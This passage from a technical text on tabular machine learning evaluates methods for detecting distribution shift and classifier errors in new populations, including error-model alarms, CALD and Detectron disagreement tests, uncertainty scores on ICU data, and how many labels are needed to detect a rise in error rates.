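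Referral improves accuracy only if reviewers are right about the referred cases more often than the classifier is. In the two-group example, the classifier is correct for about 70% of the people the group-only score refers and about 54% of those the better detector refers. If reviewers were correct 62% of the time in both situations, referral would produce about 40 fewer correct decisions with the group-only score and about 40 more with the better detector.

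If the error probability p is calibrated, a case is worth referring when p is greater than the reviewer's error rate plus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For example, if reviewers are wrong 15% of the time and a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.25. The evaluator should measure the reviewers' error rate on referred cases from the new population, since these may be harder for people too.

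### Choosing which records to label

Lahoti and colleagues also tested whether Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty can guide data collection. They trained a logistic regression without the withheld group and set aside a pool of labelled records. They ranked the pool by epistemic uncertainty, by the classifier's confidence or by Trust Score, then added the top-ranked records to the training data in rounds, retraining after each one. In another version, they added records at random. They measured accuracy on the withheld group, averaged over five runs.

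On the heart-disease data, adding 20% of the pool in order of epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy from about 0.6 to 0.9. With the other orders, accuracy stayed near 0.7 even after 40% was added. When the withheld records were red wines, adding the first 10% of the pool by epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy by 10 points, more than the other orders gained with 40%. The gains on the census and law-school data were smaller.

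The heart-disease result is less impressive than it looks because the accuracies charted in Lahoti's thesis are for Swiss patients, nearly all of whom have the disease. A classifier that learned to predict "disease" for all of them would have an accuracy above 0.9. The Swiss set is also small. If half of it was in the test, an accuracy of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of more than ten percentage points on either side. Part of the pool may also have been duplicated Cleveland records.

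It is also unclear why epistemic uncertainty did so much better. With logistic regression, it was hardly better than confidence or Trust Score at identifying foreign patients, so its advantage can't come from finding many more of them. Either the ones it found were more useful, or the difference is partly chance.

The design leaves other questions open:

- Lahoti and colleagues used only logistic regression, so the result may not hold for a flexible classifier.
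- They sampled with replacement. A record can enter the training set several times, which gives it extra weight without adding any information.
- They did not compare their method with established ways of choosing records to label, and said that this wasn't their goal.
- They did not test the simplest alternative, which is to label people from the new group first. An organization that knows who is foreign doesn't need a score to find them.

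Risk Advisor's epistemic uncertainty identified women little better than chance on the census table, so selecting people by this score would pick women about as often as random sampling would. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found a similar weakness with neural networks. Epistemic uncertainty changed little or not at all when the census data were shifted towards the tails of the distribution, although it rose substantially on another table.

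An evaluator should therefore label a random sample from the new population before selecting further records by score. With 200 randomly chosen women and an error rate of 14%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points on either side. The sample can also reveal confident errors, which the score would rank last. Labels from referred cases can't replace this sample because they cover only people the detector scored as risky. Labeling a small random share of the cases that are not referred as well would fill this gap.

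### From diagnosis to action

Lahoti and colleagues recommend abstaining when aleatoric uncertainty is high, collecting data when epistemic uncertainty is high, and using a more flexible classifier when model uncertainty is high. These responses are sensible, but an evaluator can't reliably identify which problem is present from the scores alone. The table starts from evidence an evaluator can check, and most of its rows require some labels from the new population.

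| Finding | Likely problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Errors occur at low confidence, and similar training records are plentiful | The recorded features don't settle the outcome | Refer these cases if reviewers do better on them, or add a more informative column |
| Errors occur on records that are rare or absent in training | Gaps in the training data | Label such records and retrain; refer similar cases in the meantime |
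| An error model predicts many errors on familiar, held-out records | The classifier is too simple | Replace the classifier before adding a detector |
| People with matching records have different error rates in the two populations | Changed outcome odds | Look for a missing column, and refit the classifier and detector with labels from the new population |
| One column has a different distribution and a different relationship to the outcome | Different measurement | Correct the column before retraining |
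| The detector's AUROC is good overall but near 0.5 within a group | The score mostly identifies the group | Don't use it for referrals; refit it with errors from that group |
| The referral rate differs from the plan, but errors among the remaining cases don't | A different mix of records | Change the number of reviewers, or reset the threshold on new records |
| Reviewers are no better than the classifier on referred cases | Referral adds delay without improving decisions | Give reviewers more information or training, or test warnings instead |

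## Watching a new population before labels arrive

A hospital that starts using a classifier may wait months for the outcomes that show which predictions were wrong. Until then, it has only the new patients' records and the classifier's outputs. It can flag individual patients who differ from the training data, or compare a batch of new patients with the old population and raise an alarm if accuracy seems to have fallen. In tests on real tabular data, both approaches missed harmful changes and reacted to harmless ones, so a hospital that can obtain a few hundred outcomes should do so.

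### Flagging individual patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested whether a model's uncertainty can reveal patients from a group absent from its training data. They used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-III, about 21,000 stays) and from hospitals across the United States (eICU, about 38,000 stays). Their models predicted from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. In each test, they removed one group, such as patients of one sex, ethnicity, admission type or diagnosis, from the training data. They then measured how well confidence, entropy and disagreement among the models in an ensemble separated that group from patients like those in the training data.

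Newborns were the only group the scores identified convincingly. For emergency admissions, the scores were barely better than guessing, even though the models predicted deaths much less well in this group. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.74 for emergency patients, compared with about 0.85 for most of the models on all patients. If emergency patients were new to a hospital's model, it would make poor predictions about them without showing unusual uncertainty.

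The opposite happened when Ulmer and colleagues trained on one database and tested on the other. The two sets of records hardly overlapped, and simple models of the training data's distribution distinguished them best, but the mortality predictions still transferred well. A warning about unfamiliar patients would have been correct, but a hospital would have gained nothing by abandoning the model in response.

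They also multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10 to 10,000 to imitate a faulty device or a typing error. Most of the neural networks became more confident as the error grew, for the same reason that a logistic regression becomes more confident about someone with impossibly long working hours.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, ran a larger comparison on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston data. They tested seven models of the training data's distribution and 17 scores computed from a trained classifier. They tried each score with three types of neural network, for a total of 58 combinations. The table gives the highest OOD AUROC of any combination and the OOD AUROC of a standard neural network's confidence.

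| Training patients | New patients | Best of 58 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular unit | Other units | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| eICU, White | Other ethnic groups | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Some scores distinguished patients from another database almost perfectly, but none was much use for detecting differences in ethnicity or age. Even these values are optimistic, because an evaluator can't know in advance which combination will be best. A normalizing flow fitted to the training data had an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting MIMIC-IV patients after training on eICU, but only 0.32 for patients from other units.

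The near-perfect results may also reflect differences in hospitals' routines more than differences in their patients. Both studies' inputs included how many times staff took each measurement, so a score could separate the databases based on how often nurses recorded blood pressure.

The census shift in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* put everyone in the lowest or highest 2.5% of two influential numeric columns into the test set. It did not involve sex or race. Average epistemic uncertainty rose only from 0.027 to 0.031 in an ensemble of separately trained networks, and by even less with the other methods. By the paper's formula, only about half of the people in the shifted test set should have had extreme values, so the rise among them may have been twice as large, which is still small. Total uncertainty fell from 0.291 to 0.253 because the networks were more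 certain about these people on average, so a hospital or agency watching for a rise in total uncertainty would have missed the shift.

### An alarm built on an error model

Amoukou and colleagues monitor a new population by following the output of an error model over time:

1. Train an error model on labelled records that the classifier did not use for training.
2. On further labelled records, choose a cut-off for the predicted error. In their experiments, at most 20% of the records above it could be low-error cases, and within that limit they chose the cut-off that caught the most high-error cases.
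3. In the new population, count the share of records above the cut-off. Subtract the share of all old records that were above it despite having a low error.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower confidence limit for the result exceeds the upper limit for the share of old records that were above the cut-off and had a high error.

Suppose the cut-off flags 15% of the old population: 12% of the population is flagged with wrong predictions and 3% with right ones. If it flags 25% of the new population, the method estimates that 25 − 3 = 22% of new records are both flagged and wrong. That is well above 12%, so the alarm sounds if there are enough records.

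The subtraction assumes that the share of correct predictions above the cut-off hasn't risen. If all ten extra points came from correct predictions, the alarm would be false. The assumption held in only about half of the paper's experiments, but in the others the rise was often less than one percentage point.

The method checks for an alarm after every new record, so it uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals, which would eventually cause a false alarm by chance when checked this often. Amoukou and colleagues took the confidence sequence from a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas for populations whose labels arrive immediately.

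Their largest test of natural shifts used the Folktables income task. For each state, counting Puerto Rico as one, they trained a random forest and an error model on 2014 data, then monitored the forest on the other 50 states over five years, or 250 state-years. Each run began with records from the original population and switched to the new population at record 3,300.

| | Error-model cut-off | Average predicted error |
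|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts detected | 48% | 1% |
| Alarms that were false | 1.9% | 19% |
| Mean time of detection | Record 3,727 | Record 4,945 |

The cut-off worked far better than averaging the error model's predictions. It took a mean of 427 records after the switch to detect a shift, but it missed half of the harmful shifts. Some of the missed shifts were probably tiny, since the study counted any increase in the error rate as harmful. Others may have come from changes in the outcome odds, which often account for most of the accuracy lost between states. An error model trained in one state can't detect these changes.

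The low share of false alarms also depends on how many of the shifts were harmful. If 90% were harmful, even alarms raised at random would be false only 10% of the time.

The alarm uses the average over all records since monitoring began, so the 3,300 old records dilute any change and delay the alarm. By record 3,727, only 11% of the records had come from the new state. An evaluator who knows when a classifier moves to a new hospital can avoid this delay by starting to count on that date.

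### An alarm built on forced disagreement

Another kind of alarm relies on disagreement between classifiers. Detectron, for example, trains new classifiers to agree with the original one on the old population and disagree with it on the new batch. It raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often on the new batch.

Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own method on a health-survey table, in runs where the first 1,300 records contained no shift. With the first 100 records, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs, all of them false. With 8,593 records, it detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. They explain that when the old data doesn't determine the answers for an unfamiliar batch, a classifier can be perfectly accurate on that batch and still disagree with another classifier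 that is equally good on the old data.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to tabular foundation models. Its method, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), briefly retrains only the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns its internal representation of a record into class probabilities. CALD needs an anchor, a fixed set of labelled records from the old population that the model doesn't receive as training examples.

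1. Take a batch of 128 records from the old population and store the model's predictions for them.
2. Retrain the decoder for 50 steps with two goals: to predict the true labels of the anchor, and to predict the opposite of the stored labels for the batch.
3. Record the loss on the anchor, which is lower when the model gives the true labels higher probabilities. Then restore the original decoder.
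4. Repeat this with 50 batches from the old population to get a reference set of losses.
5. Do the same with a batch from the new population. Raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the lowest 5% of the reference losses.

A low loss triggers the alarm because it suggests that the new records differ from the anchor. If the batch resembles the anchor, the decoder has to make opposite predictions for similar records, so learning to reverse its predictions on the batch makes it less accurate on the anchor. If the new records occupy a different part of the network's internal representation, the decoder can reverse its predictions there and still fit the anchor well.

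For each batch from an unchanged population, the probability of a false alarm is at most 0.05 + 1/(50 + 1), or about 7%. If a clinic tested one batch a week and each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%. The confidence sequence in the error-model alarm covers the whole monitoring period, provided its assumption about correct predictions holds.

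Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL. The table shows how often CALD and two simpler alarms went off on four of these datasets. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record's internal representation is from those of the training data, accounting for how the coordinates vary together.

| Data | Change in accuracy, in points | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
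|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Folktables income | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% | 88% |
| UCI heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 74% | 100% |

The Adult result is the best argument for CALD. The models were more accurate on the shifted group, yet the confidence method raised an alarm for every batch, while CALD raised none. One possible reason is that confidence also changes when a group is easier to classify. But on the readmission data, CALD also raised false alarms, flagging nearly every batch even though accuracy rose slightly.

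On Folktables, CALD almost never raised an alarm with TabPFN as the foundation model, but it raised one for more than half of the batches with TabICL, whose decoder is about ten times larger. By the study's definition, these alarms were false because the loss of 3.1 points was below the 4.8-point threshold for harm. An organization that would act on a three-point loss would prefer to have the alarms.

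For heart disease, the Mahalanobis alarm flagged every batch and CALD flagged 71%. But a distance alarm is weak evidence of harm if it also flags every batch of an easier population. If the heart data was split by hospital, differences in how hospitals recorded missing values could also have made the new batches easy to recognize.

The heart data is too small for this design, which needs 50 reference batches of 128 patients, or 6,400 in total. The four databases contain only 920 patients, so the batches must reuse the same people many times. The batches' losses may therefore vary less than those of independent batches, which would make false alarms more common than intended.

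A more serious caveat applies to all the CALD results in the table. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each retraining step, for each dataset and model using batches they knew were shifted. An evaluator watching a new hospital has no such batches, and the limit on false alarms doesn't cover a learning rate chosen this way. Nguyen and colleagues report that one fixed rate gave similar detection on average and kept false alarms close to the limit. But with TabPFN at a fixed rate, the average anchor loss was almost the same for shifted heart batches as for familiar ones. The 71% may therefore depend on tuning that a hospital couldn't do.

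### What the inputs can't reveal

Even a perfect measurement of how much the inputs have changed would not show whether accuracy has fallen. Let e(x) again be the probability that the prediction for record x is wrong. If the outcome odds for each record stay the same, then

change in error rate = sum over x of (new share of x − old share of x) × e(x)

Accuracy therefore depends on whether the new population has a larger share of the kinds of records that the classifier often gets wrong. If half of a population's cases are routine, with a 5% error rate, and half are difficult, with a 40% error rate, the overall error rate is 22.5%.

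| Change in the population | New error rate |
|---|---|
| 35% of people move from difficult to routine records | 10% |
| 35% of people move from routine to difficult records | 35% |
| A new kind of record, also with 5% errors, replaces 35 points of the routine ones | 22.5% |

In each row, 35% of the population has changed, so an alarm that measures only the size of the change treats the rows alike. An error model can do better because it estimates e(x), which gives more weight to shifts towards difficult records. But it may have no basis for its estimate in the last row, where the records are of a new kind.

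Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for their setting. The drop in accuracy depends only on how many people move into or out of the region where the model is wrong, but the anchor loss also responds to changes elsewhere. They conclude that no alarm based only on the model's internal representation can match harm perfectly. Their proof that a shifted batch lowers the anchor loss covers only extreme shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten datasets where they checked it.

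Concept shift is harder for these methods to detect because it can change the odds of the outcome without changing the inputs or predictions. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate will then go off only 5% of the time, even if the classifier is now wrong about most people. Nguyen and colleagues say CALD isn't meant for concept shift or pure label shift.

A change in outcome shares can also cause false alarms. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that assigns breast tumours to one of six subtypes. They wanted to detect from its predictions alone whether a subtype was absent from a new group of patients. This differs from detecting lost accuracy, but both depend on calibration because the evaluator sets the threshold on the old population and assumes it will hold on the new one.

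Each simulated group of patients included every subtype, so any alarm was false. The table gives the number of false alarms in 20 groups at three levels of covariate shift, from none to strong.

| Detector | Same subtype shares | Changed subtype shares |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on estimated subtype shares | 3, 2, 11 | 20, 18, 19 |
| Calibrated on predicted probabilities | 11, 9, 7 | 20, 20, 20 |
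| Estimated subtype shares, fixed threshold | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 3, 5 |

The two calibrated detectors raised false alarms in nearly every group once the shares changed. A subtype that has become rarer can look like one that has disappeared, and we can't tell from the old population how much rarer it might naturally become. Moving a detector calibrated in Cleveland, where 46% of the heart patients had the disease, to Switzerland, where 94% did, would change the shares in this way.

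The same study shows how a written definition can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the predictions. The classifier assigned 75 of 987 patients in a real external dataset to the claudin-low subtype. The dataset used a five-subtype standard that doesn't include claudin-low, so all 75 counted as errors. A standard method for estimating outcome shares from predictions put claudin-low at 7.5% of these patients, when the correct figure was zero. Removing claudin-low from the allowed answers raised the measured accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7% without retraining. An evaluator should therefore compare the two populations' label definitions before running any alarm.

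### How many labels to collect

Labeling a random sample of the new population measures the error rate directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the smallest increase in error the organization wants to detect.

The 4.8-point threshold in the CALD study is a useful starting point. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true value by chance. For the difference between two samples of N people each, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is √(ln 20 / N), or 0.048 when N = 1,280. For a five-point limit, an evaluator would need about 1,200 labels from each population.

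This is more than most evaluators need, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any error rate, including 50%, where samples vary most. An evaluator often already knows the old error rate, a, from a large test set. To detect a rise to b with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the usual normal approximation gives the number of new labels as

n = [1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.84 × √(b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

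Suppose a hospital's classifier was wrong about 15% of its old patients, and the hospital wants to know if the rate has reached 20%. Then √(0.15 × 0.85) = 0.357 and √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.40, so

n = (0.587 + 0.337)² / 0.05² ≈ 342

The hospital should obtain the true outcomes for 342 randomly chosen new patients and act if the classifier was wrong about 63 or more of them. If the error rate were still 15%, the classifier would make about 51 errors on average, and would make 63 or more less than 5% of the time. If the rate had risen to 20%, the check would detect the increase nearly 80% of the time.

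| Error rate to detect, up from 15% | Labels for an 80% chance | Labels for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2,041 | 2,856 |
| 20% | 342 | 484 |
| 25% | 91 | 131 |
| 30% | 43 | 62 |

A small number of labels is enough to detect a large failure. When accuracy fell by 15.6 points on heart-disease data, CALD flagged 71% of batches of 128 patients. If the old error rate had been 15%, labelling the 128 patients in a batch would detect such a fall about 99% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. But detecting a two-point rise in the error rate requires thousands of labels, so an alarm that needs no labels may be the only practical way to look for one.

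Several practical details affect the number:

- If the old error rate also comes from a small sample, the hospital needs more labels. Detecting a rise from 15% to 20% with two samples of equal size takes about 713 labels from each population.
- Each group that matters needs its own sample. If 15% of new patients are women, finding 342 women by random selection means labelling about 2,280 patients, so it is better to draw women and men separately.
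- The calculation assumes one check at the planned sample size. An evaluator who wants to check after every label needs a confidence sequence.
- The sample must include patients whom doctors would not otherwise have tested.

Using risk scores to divide people into groups before sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. In the invented census example, 54% of men have a type of record with 5% errors and 46% have one with 40% errors. The most efficient plan takes about a third of the sample from the easier type and two thirds from the harder one, then weights each group's error rate by its share of the population. This plan needs about 29% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. If the scores are wrong about the new population, the plan saves fewer labels, but the estimated error rate is still unbiased because the selection within each group is random.
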